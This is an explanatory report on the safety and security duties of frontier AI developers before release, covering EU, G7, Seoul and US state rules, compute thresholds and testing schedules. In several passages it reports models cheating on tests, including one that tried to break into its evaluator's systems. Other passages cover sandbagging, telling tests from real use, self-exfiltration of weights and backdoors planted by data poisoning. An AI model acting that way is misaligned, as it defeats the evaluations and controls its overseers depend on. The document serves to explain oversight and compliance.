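# Safety and Security Obligations for AI Developers During Model Development and Training

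## The stages of building a model and the rules that apply to them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A company works on such a model for months before any customer can use it. During those months, staff store, run and test versions of the model, and sometimes use them for work. Between 2023 and 2026, governments and companies drew up several sets of rules that apply before a model's release. Some are voluntary and some are law. All of them cover both the harm a model could do and the protection of the model against theft and tampering.

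### From data to release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review to which more than 100 experts contributed, divides AI development into six stages: data collection, pretraining, post-training, system integration, deployment, and monitoring after release. In practice the stages overlap, and developers go back and forth between them. The data, labour and computing power for a leading system now cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

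Developers start by collecting a huge number of examples from across the internet, removing duplicates and filtering out some of the harmful material. Because anyone can publish online, anyone can plant text there in the hope that a developer will collect it. This is a form of data poisoning, in which an attacker adds examples to the training data to give the finished model a specific flaw, such as a secret phrase that switches off its refusals. An employee with access to the stored dataset could add such examples directly. Even if nobody has tampered with the data, a model trained on virology papers may be better able to help with harmful biological work, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

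Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to make predictions, such as the next word in a text, from a very large amount of data. As it does, the training program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to refuse any requests. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so from this point on the weights are worth stealing. Copying them costs almost nothing compared with training them, and a thief who takes a base model gets it without the restraints that the developer planned to add later.

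Those restraints come largely from post-training, the later training that shapes the behaviour and skills of a pretrained model. Developers show the model examples of good answers, reward the answers that human raters prefer, and reward correct results in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check them. Human approval is an imperfect measure of good behaviour, so training too heavily on it can make a model flattering or deceptive. Further training can also remove safeguards, so an employee who can alter the weights could undo the developer's work.

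Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, so this scheme does not treat testing as a separate stage. Many tests now involve agents, which are models given tools, such as a web browser, to carry out tasks on a computer. Developers usually run these tests in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep the model from affecting real systems. If the sandbox has a gap, the model may act outside it. The most serious case is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. This makes test results harder to trust, since dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

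A developer may use a model internally, for example to write code or do research, before releasing it or without ever releasing it. This is called internal deployment. Developers often add content filters and similar protections only during system integration, when they combine the model with other software to make a product, so employees may use a version without them. An employee could use that version to plan a cyberattack, and a model with access to the company's code could cause unintended damage. Outsiders would struggle to notice either, because the public and policymakers know even less about systems in internal use than about released ones.

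Release is the last stage, but sources define deployment differently. Bengio and colleagues count internal use as a form of deployment. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the policy archive AGORA's copy of the state's 2025 statute, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for development or evaluation. Under this definition, a company can use a model internally for a year before deploying it. The statute therefore covers internal use separately, and "before deployment" refers to a longer period there than in Bengio and colleagues' scientific review.

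### Safety and security

In this field, safety concerns harm that a model does or that people do with it, such as when a model gives a novice usable instructions for a biological weapon. Security concerns protecting the model and its infrastructure, including the weights, training data, algorithms and servers, from threats such as a burglary at the data centre. Safety and security staff often have different training, and a company could in principle run the two as separate programmes.

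The codes combine safety and security because a security failure can undo the safety work. Filters on a model's answers and checks on its users run on the developer's own servers. A thief who runs the stolen weights elsewhere avoids both and can then train the model to stop refusing requests. Bengio and colleagues describe the same difficulty when a developer chooses to publish a model's weights, because the developer cannot recall them and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

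Some events also belong to both safety and security. Self-exfiltration resembles a theft of weights, but the model itself takes them. An employee who misuses an unreleased model is an insider threat in the security sense and a source of harm in the safety sense. The level of security a model needs also depends on what the model can do, which safety tests assess. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies, as Bengio and colleagues summarise them, evidence of more dangerous abilities can call for both stronger safeguards on use and stronger protection of the weights.

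The two aims can conflict because outside examiners need access to judge whether a model is safe, and every additional person with access is a security risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires independent audits. An auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, but the developer may insist that the auditor read it on the premises and copy nothing.

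### Four kinds of obligation

The rules differ in how firmly they bind a developer. Principles describe what developers ought to do, but each developer decides whether and how to follow them. A developer that breaks a public promise mainly risks its reputation. Following a European-style code is one accepted way for developers to show that they comply with a law, but they may show it in other ways. A statutory duty applies whether or not the developer agrees to it.

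| Instrument | Kind of obligation | Addressed to | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code (G7) | Principle | Organisations developing the most advanced AI systems | October 2023 |
| Seoul Commitments | Public promise | The companies that made them | May 2024 |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Code for showing compliance | Providers of the most advanced models that choose to sign | July 2025 |
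| Article 55, EU AI Act | Statutory duty | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| SB 53 (California) | Statutory duty | Frontier developers, with more for large ones | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Statutory duty | Frontier developers, with more for large ones | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Statutory duty | Frontier developers, with more for large ones | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |

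The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued the Hiroshima Code in October 2023 under Japan's presidency. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, as Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs titles it, offers "voluntary guidance" for every stage from design to use. It is meant for universities, civil society groups and public bodies as well as companies. It is also meant to be provisional. Organisations should follow it while governments work on more lasting and detailed rules, and each jurisdiction may carry it out in its own way. A reporting scheme for developers followed, and at least 20 had published reports under it by the time Bengio and colleagues wrote.

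Seven months later, 16 companies made the Seoul Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced around the AI Seoul Summit. AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), dates from 21 May 2024, and officials had added more organisations to it by February 2025. The companies called the commitments voluntary and reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, if they explained the changes publicly.

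In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act imposes legal obligations on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that can arise from the most capable models. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep their models secure both digitally and physically. The article also applies before release, because the risks it covers include those that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use, as quoted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. EU legislators amended the Act in 2026 through a package known as the AI Omnibus, but the main obligations on general-purpose models stayed generally unchanged,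 according to the law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026).

Article 55 is short and does not explain what a sufficient evaluation looks like. The EU Code provides that detail. Independent experts drafted it, and it was published on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its transparency and copyright chapters concern all providers of general-purpose models, while its third chapter, Safety and Security, concerns only the few whose models carry systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced that it would not sign.

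A company that does not sign the code must still comply with *Article 55*, whose second paragraph requires it to show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The legal benefit of signing is less clear than some accounts suggest. CSET writes that signatories enjoy a "presumption of conformity", so that regulators will treat adherence to the code as compliance with the Act, but the article uses that phrase for harmonised standards, a more formal type of European technical document. The European Commission describes the benefit more modestly, as less paperwork and more legal certainty. On either reading, companies probably have a strong practical reason to sign, since they would otherwise have to build a case for compliance from nothing.

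American duties come from the states. California's law, SB 53, has the longest history. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and convened a group of experts whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than a set amount of computing power. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

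Amendments brought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act close to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that its duties were broad and not specific enough. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had already agreed changes with the legislature, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replace the earlier article with a new one, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. The new article covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

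Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, describes it as the first of the three laws to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, and as part of an emerging patchwork. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) instead describes three "substantially harmonized" laws that amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will operate their models in all three states anyway. The laws' definitions support the second view. All three define "catastrophic risk" in nearly identical words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. All three also include risk from a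 developer's "development" and "storage" of a model, so the definition covers models the developer has never released. The laws do differ on deadlines, registration and audits, and companies' compliance staff will have to deal with those differences.

### Safety frameworks

Almost all of these instruments involve a safety framework, a published document in which a company sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The framework usually centres on "if-then" commitments. The company picks a danger, such as help with biological weapons, and describes a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it will act. It then tests its models against that threshold. If a model reaches it, the company applies measures it named in advance, such as tighter security around the weights, closer monitoring of users, or a halt to development. The company writes these commitments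 early so that it decides how to respond before it has a finished product and a launch date to protect.

Several developers began voluntarily publishing frameworks on severe risks in 2023. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies each promised to publish one by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or revised a framework during 2025. Signatories to the EU Code also commit, first of all, to having a framework, although CSET notes that they need to publish only a summary, and only in limited circumstances.

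California's legislators observed in the findings of SB 53 that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them gave the public consistent and sufficient information. New York's legislators repeated the observation almost word for word. To address this, both states required every large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework.

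Because a developer must now "comply with" its own framework, promises that were once voluntary can bind it by statute, and breaking them is a violation of the law. The legislators prescribed the topics a framework must cover but left the standards to the companies. A large developer in California must describe how it approaches ten matters, including its thresholds, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased weights, but it chooses the thresholds itself. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer vague wording, since a company takes on more legal risk by promising to halt training at a stated test score than by promising to take appropriate steps. New York's version requires slightly more, a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" the same ten matters, and the effect of this difference will depend largely on how strictly the state's regulator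 reads that phrase.

A company can also rewrite its framework, but all three state laws require it to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Signatories to the European code choose their own level of acceptable risk but must define it in advance, which CSET explains is meant to stop them from simply adjusting it when a release decision is near.

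## When a developer's duties begin

A developer cannot measure a model's abilities until it is at least partly trained, but it can estimate the size of a training run before the run starts. Legislators in Europe and the United States therefore tie most duties to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

### Thresholds of compute and revenue

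In the European Union, a model must count as general-purpose before these duties begin. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act, a model normally qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with about one billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, typically takes that much compute. A model that can only play chess would not qualify, even if it were trained with ten times as much.

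The safety and security duties start at a compute threshold a hundred times higher. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models in capability, which makes it a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* cites a 2024 estimate that a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if criteria such as test results and the number of users show that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

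The California, New York and Illinois laws set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. A Senate amendment to the Illinois bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The signed Illinois act's thresholds are "materially identical" to California's and New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A law firm's client alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, also gives 10^26 as New York's figure.

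The states count a developer as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York at first used compute for this test too, before its legislators switched to California's revenue threshold. Under the revenue test, a new company with rich investors but no sales could train one of the world's largest models without counting as a large developer. Its status would change only on the 1 January after its first year above $500 million. The EU presumption has no revenue test.

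In California, a developer's duties probably begin when the training run starts. The law covers developers that have only begun to train a frontier model, and including them would add little if their duties began only once training passed 10^26 operations. In New York, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. The Illinois bill contained a similar ban starting 1 January 2027, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Both measures require the developer to file a form and pay a charge, which is much less demanding than obtaining a licence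 to train.

### A worked estimate

For many large language models, two numbers are enough for a good estimate. The Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens (the words and word fragments the model processes). For each token, running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives the 6.

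Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

This is four and a half times the EU line and less than half the American one. The developer would owe the EU duties if it planned to sell the model in Europe, but this model alone would not bring it under any of the three state laws. With the same number of parameters, the model would need about 33 trillion tokens to reach the American line of 10^26. It would pass the EU line after 3.3 trillion tokens, a little over a fifth of the way through training.

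The approximation works for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, the total parameter count would give too high a figure.

A developer can instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieves. The Commission's examples assume that Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and runs at 50% utilisation. At that rate, 20,000 chips would finish the example run in about 53 days. The Commission accepts any method accurate to within 30%. That margin doesn't matter for a run of 4.5 × 10^25 operations, but it does near a threshold, because a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 could be slightly above 10^25.

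### Why compute is an imperfect measure

Pretraining no longer accounts for all of a model's training compute. Suppose the developer in the example then uses another 6 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning. The total becomes 1.05 × 10^26, and the model crosses the American threshold during post-training, some time after the base model was finished. Both the EU and the state definitions count this later compute. The total is harder to forecast as a result, because developers often decide how much post-training to do after seeing the first results. The Commission tells providers that expect to stay below the EU threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life.

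The simple formula, 6 × P × D, also undercounts compute in reinforcement learning. A model may write many answers for each one it learns from, and the formula leaves out the compute used to write them. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

| Counts toward the EU total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other updates to the weights | Safety tests and other purely diagnostic work |
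| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merges into the model | Training a "parent" model used in distillation |
| | Training reward models, which score the main model's answers |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

The exception for distillation is probably the most important. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and the smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability with far less compute. A developer could use 10^26 FLOP to train the larger model and report less than 10^25 for the smaller one it sells.

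A more efficient training method can also bring a model below the EU threshold without making it less dangerous. If the method halves the compute needed for a given ability, a model that would have taken 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes 9 × 10^24. The training total excludes the compute used in the research that produced the method. It also excludes the compute the model later uses to answer, although the EU Code tells signatories to consider this because it affects what the model can do.

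The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" and can change the threshold to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. Under the Act, it can also designate a capable model below the threshold, and a provider can contest the presumption for a model above it. The state laws define a frontier model partly by compute, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations does not qualify, however capable it is.

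### Notifying the Commission

The developer in the example cannot wait until a fifth of the run is over to notify the Commission. Article 52 requires a provider to do so without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model meets the compute threshold or the provider knows that it will. Because companies reserve chips well ahead of a large run, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pretraining begins and to notify based on that estimate.

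The notice must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated or estimated it. In the same notice, the provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, for example by forecasting its benchmark scores. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the category, because a model that needs safeguards still carries the risk. For a model just above 10^25 FLOP, it should get easier over time to argue that its capabilities are too limited to pose systemic risk, because the Act's standard of comparison is the most advanced models at the time.

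If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway and may fine the provider. Developers that were already training such a model on 2 August 2025, or planning to, had two weeks from that date to notify. Providers of models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. Under the Commission's test, it does so if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that threshold would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

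For companies that signed the EU Code, notification also sets a deadline. The code's text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires a signatory to confirm its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The signatory then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. If the developer in the example notified on the first day of its 53-day run, its framework would have to be ready while the model was still training. The full risk assessment can wait until shortly before release, with lighter tests at trigger points before then.

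### The dispute over Article 2(8)

All this assumes that the AI Act applies to a model still in training, but Article 2(8) suggests that it does not. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before they are placed on the market or put into service. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. Yet signatories to the EU Code promise to assess and limit risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, that lifecycle starts with the large pretraining run, so it doesn't include smaller experimental runs before then.

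A developer's lawyer could argue that Article 2(8) settles the matter. The phrase about the whole lifecycle comes from recitals 114 and 115, which are part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, and EU case law does not let a recital override an article. Recital 25 also supports the exclusion, since it states that the rules should not apply to "product-oriented research" before release. So does the definition of a provider, which covers someone who develops a model and places it on the market. A company in the middle of its first training run has not yet placed a model on the market. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

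*Internal Deployment EU AI Act*, a web summary by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, takes this view and puts both pretraining and post-training outside the Act. The longer memorandum behind it, Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), leaves it unclear which activities before deployment are exempt. If the exclusion does cover training, the duties begin at release. They would still affect training indirectly, because a provider that had kept no records and assessed no risks could not comply on the day it released the model.

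The European Commission treats Article 2(8) as a general rule with exceptions. In its published answers to common questions, it quotes the exclusion and then lists duties that apply during development if the developer intends to put the model on the market: notification, records of training and testing, and the assessment of systemic risk. Article 52 is the best evidence for this reading. A duty to notify when a model "will" meet the threshold would have almost no purpose if nothing applied before release. The argument about recitals does not apply to this duty, because it is in an article.

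Article 55 gives the Commission's reading less support. It covers risks from a model's "development" but doesn't specify when the developer must assess them. The Commission's reading therefore seems strong for notification but more doubtful for continuous risk assessment during training. A developer would still be unwise to rely on that doubt, because the Commission enforces these duties and the companies that signed the EU Code have promised to act throughout the model's lifecycle.

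### Models that stay inside the firm

The dispute matters most when a developer never releases its model. If the company in the example gave its model only to its own staff, duties that depended on a public release would never begin.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market even without a public release if the developer uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. It is unclear whether a coding assistant for the company's engineers is essential in this sense. A parent model that the company distils into its commercial product is more likely to qualify. Recital 97 exempts purely internal uses that meet neither condition, but the Commission said in earlier answers that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The guidelines do not repeat this in their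 list of examples, so it is somewhat unclear how firmly the Commission holds that position.

Pistillo reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Staff usually work with a model through an AI system that connects it to tools and files, rather than with the bare weights, and the Act covers a provider that puts a system into service for its "own use in the Union". Under recital 97, a provider's model counts as placed on the market once it is part of such a system. Using the model inside the company would then trigger the Act, while leaving it unused on a server would not. Pistillo still calls the question open. One difficulty is that a company whose model runs in Texas and serves only staff in California has little connection with the Union unless someone there uses the model's output.

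Article 2(6) could also let developers avoid these duties, since it exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A company might claim this exemption for a model that automates AI research. Pistillo argues for a narrow exemption and borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which treats small, controlled scientific work differently from research aimed at a product. A model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it would probably be exempt, but one that makes the company's training pipeline more efficient probably would not. Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. CERN's particle collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and EU data protection law counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific.

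The American states largely avoid these questions because their definitions depend on training a model, whether or not the developer offers it to customers. The example model would be too small for their laws to cover. The laws would cover a developer that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model for its own use, and large developers have separate duties on internal use.

### Timing in the voluntary codes

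The voluntary codes apply earlier in development, but their wording is looser. The Hiroshima Code, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, asks organisations to identify and reduce risks "throughout the development" of advanced systems and to test them at several checkpoints, particularly before deployment. It covers the design stage only "when and as applicable".

In the Seoul Commitments, as reproduced by AGORA, the companies promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". Because "as appropriate" qualifies only the assessments before and during training, a company could decide that an assessment before a particular run was not appropriate and still say that it had kept its promise. Even so, the commitments expressly mention the time before training, which the Commission's lifecycle leaves out.

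Neither text uses a compute threshold. The Seoul companies defined frontier AI as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Before training, a developer can only predict whether its model will do so, and the planned compute is one of the few facts it can base that prediction on.

### Lighter duties for similar models and small firms

Under the EU Code, a signatory can do less for a "similarly safe or safer model", one that compares well with a "safe reference model". The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time, so a new model might qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. For a risk where the model qualifies, the signatory need not give independent evaluators free access to study it after release. Otherwise, that access would include the model version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning.

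The signatory claims this status itself, but it must justify the claim in the report it sends to the AI Office before release. It must show that the reference model meets the code's safety criteria and that the new model meets the similarity criteria. The rule saves the most work for developers that release frequent small updates. It does not postpone notification or remove the general duty to assess risk during training, although Samwald and colleagues separately allow signatories to reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

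Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", get relief mainly on paperwork. They may write less detailed reports to the extent their size requires, and they can ask the AI Office for help arranging outside evaluation. The code also allows them to be exempted from some reporting commitments. They still have to assess and limit the risks of a model above the EU line, whereas a frontier developer below the American revenue line escapes most of the state duties.

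## Testing a model for dangerous abilities during training

A model gains abilities throughout training, so a test result can be out of date within weeks. Developers therefore test a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. Under the EU Code, which has the most detailed procedure for this, signatories run quick tests at intervals during training and a thorough assessment before release.

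### Trigger points

A trigger point is a predefined moment when a developer runs extra tests. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lets each signatory define its trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, who can use the model, how much computing power the model may use to produce an answer, or which tools it can use. The signatory must describe and justify its choice in its safety framework. The code sets no minimum number of tests and no maximum gap between them, so two companies could both follow it and test at very different rates.

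A developer probably needs several kinds of trigger point, because a model can become more dangerous in several ways. Compute is a reasonable guide during pretraining, when abilities tend to rise with the amount of training. It is a poor guide afterwards, because a short period of post-training can teach a model a new skill, such as using a web browser. Letting a finished model reason for longer can also raise its scores without changing the weights. Risk also rises when several hundred employees start using a model, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

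The code allows "lighter-touch" tests at these points, and they need not meet its quality standards for evaluations. For example, a signatory could give the model a few hundred virology questions and have a computer mark the answers overnight. If the results are worse than expected, the signatory should widen or deepen its testing, or go straight to a full assessment.

### The four-step assessment

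A full assessment has four steps: identify the risks, analyse each one, decide whether they are acceptable, and, if they are not, add protections and start again from the first step. Signatories look for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Whatever else they find, they must always assess four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** a model makes an attack or accident much easier to bring about, or much worse.
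- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. For example, someone with a basic science degree might use the model to produce a known pathogen. The signatory would first gather information that does not depend on the model, such as past incidents, expert opinion and a review of the training data, and then test the model. Question sets are cheap to run, but a human uplift study gives more direct evidence because it compares how well people do a task with and without the model. The code also requires some open-ended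 testing, in which testers look for behaviour that nobody thought to put in a question set.

The developer uses all this to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It can give the estimate as a number or in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". It then decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the estimate with limits it set earlier, allowing a margin for error.

Signatories must complete this process at least once before placing a model on the market. They must repeat it when they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, and generally every six months for their most capable models on the market.

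Signatories promise to continue developing a model only while its risks are acceptable. Because of this timing, however, they may be judging those risks from automated tests alone until shortly before release. A company could let its engineers use a model for two months on that evidence, unless the internal use counted as placing the model on the market.

### What counts as a valid test

A test can show that a model has an ability, but showing that it lacks one is much harder, because a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to ask. Elicitation means bringing out everything a model can do, for example with better prompts, more time to reason, extra tools or some additional training on similar tasks.

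Appendix 3 of the code sets two minimum standards for elicitation. Testers must match the skill of the people who would misuse the model in the scenario. If those people could train away its refusals, the testers must do so too. Testers must also test the model the way customers will use it, so a model that will be sold with coding tools must be tested with them. Where appropriate, the evaluation team should get the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses every question about viruses scores zero on a virology test however much virology it knows.

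Testers must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had found by December 2025 that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to. It had no evidence of models doing so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). In December 2025, AISI also published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

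A full assessment needs evaluations with three further qualities. Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test itself. External validity means the result is a good guide to what the model does outside the test. Reproducibility means other people can rerun the test and get a consistent result.

Cheating threatens a test's internal validity, because a model that finds the answers gets a high score without having the ability being tested. AISI describes a cyber test that was impossible to solve because staff had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. AISI uses a monitor to count such attempts and treats the counts as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some.

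Tests need to be realistic for their results to apply outside the test, but realistic tests can be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people outside the exercise. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing only after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. A developer testing a partly trained model faces the same trade-off between realism and safety, with less knowledge of how the model behaves.

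Good tests also need people and time. Under the code, testing teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger in question. A doctorate, a published test method or three years of relevant work can serve as evidence of this expertise. The teams may need to see the model's internal signals and written reasoning as well as its answers. They need computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers to fix bugs that would make the model look weaker than it is. For most risks and methods, the code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for designing or adapting a test, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. This is not a fixed minimum, but a company that allowed only one week would need to explain why.

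For a full assessment, signatories must use qualified evaluators who have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, as well as their own team. Signatories are exempt if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model, or if they searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, which helps keep the questions from the people training the next model.

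### A six-month testing calendar

The example model in the previous section took 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. With about 9,400 of the same chips instead of 20,000, pretraining would take 16 weeks. Suppose post-training takes another six weeks and the developer then sets aside four weeks, or 20 business days, for final tests, so the whole project lasts 26 weeks. The intervals below are invented, but a calendar like this would fit the code.

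| Week | Stage | Trigger | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Planning | None | Forecast the model's abilities; notify the Commission |
| 4, 8 and 12 | Pretraining, at 25%, 50% and 75% of planned compute | Training compute | Automated question sets, on a copy with brief training in following instructions |
| 16 | Base model complete | Development stage | The same questions, plus short hacking and laboratory-planning tasks |
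| 18 | Engineers about to start using the model | User access | Tests of how the model behaves with the company's own tools |
| 20 | Model gets a web browser and more time to reason | Tools and inference compute | Earlier tasks again, under the new conditions |
| 23 to 26 | Candidate for release | Planned release | Full assessment by internal and external teams |

The developer should start looking for outside evaluators well before week 23. A 20-day public call would have to open by about week 13 to leave time for contracts and security checks.

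The last four weeks would be tight. If the developer retrains the model in week 25 to fix a problem, it has to work out which results still apply to the new version. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must add protections and repeat the assessment, which will probably delay the release. Outsiders would first test the model in week 23 on this calendar, five weeks after the company's engineers began using it.

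### The voluntary codes and the companies' own schedules

Neither the Hiroshima Code nor the Seoul Commitments include trigger points, a standard for elicitation or a suggested testing period. A company that ran only the tests in weeks 23 to 26 could still claim to have met the Seoul Commitments, but it would struggle to claim the same for the Hiroshima Code, which calls for both internal and independent external testing at more than one checkpoint.

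The companies' early frameworks set more exact testing intervals. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at every doubling. Google DeepMind's first framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. All three companies have since moved away from these fixed intervals.

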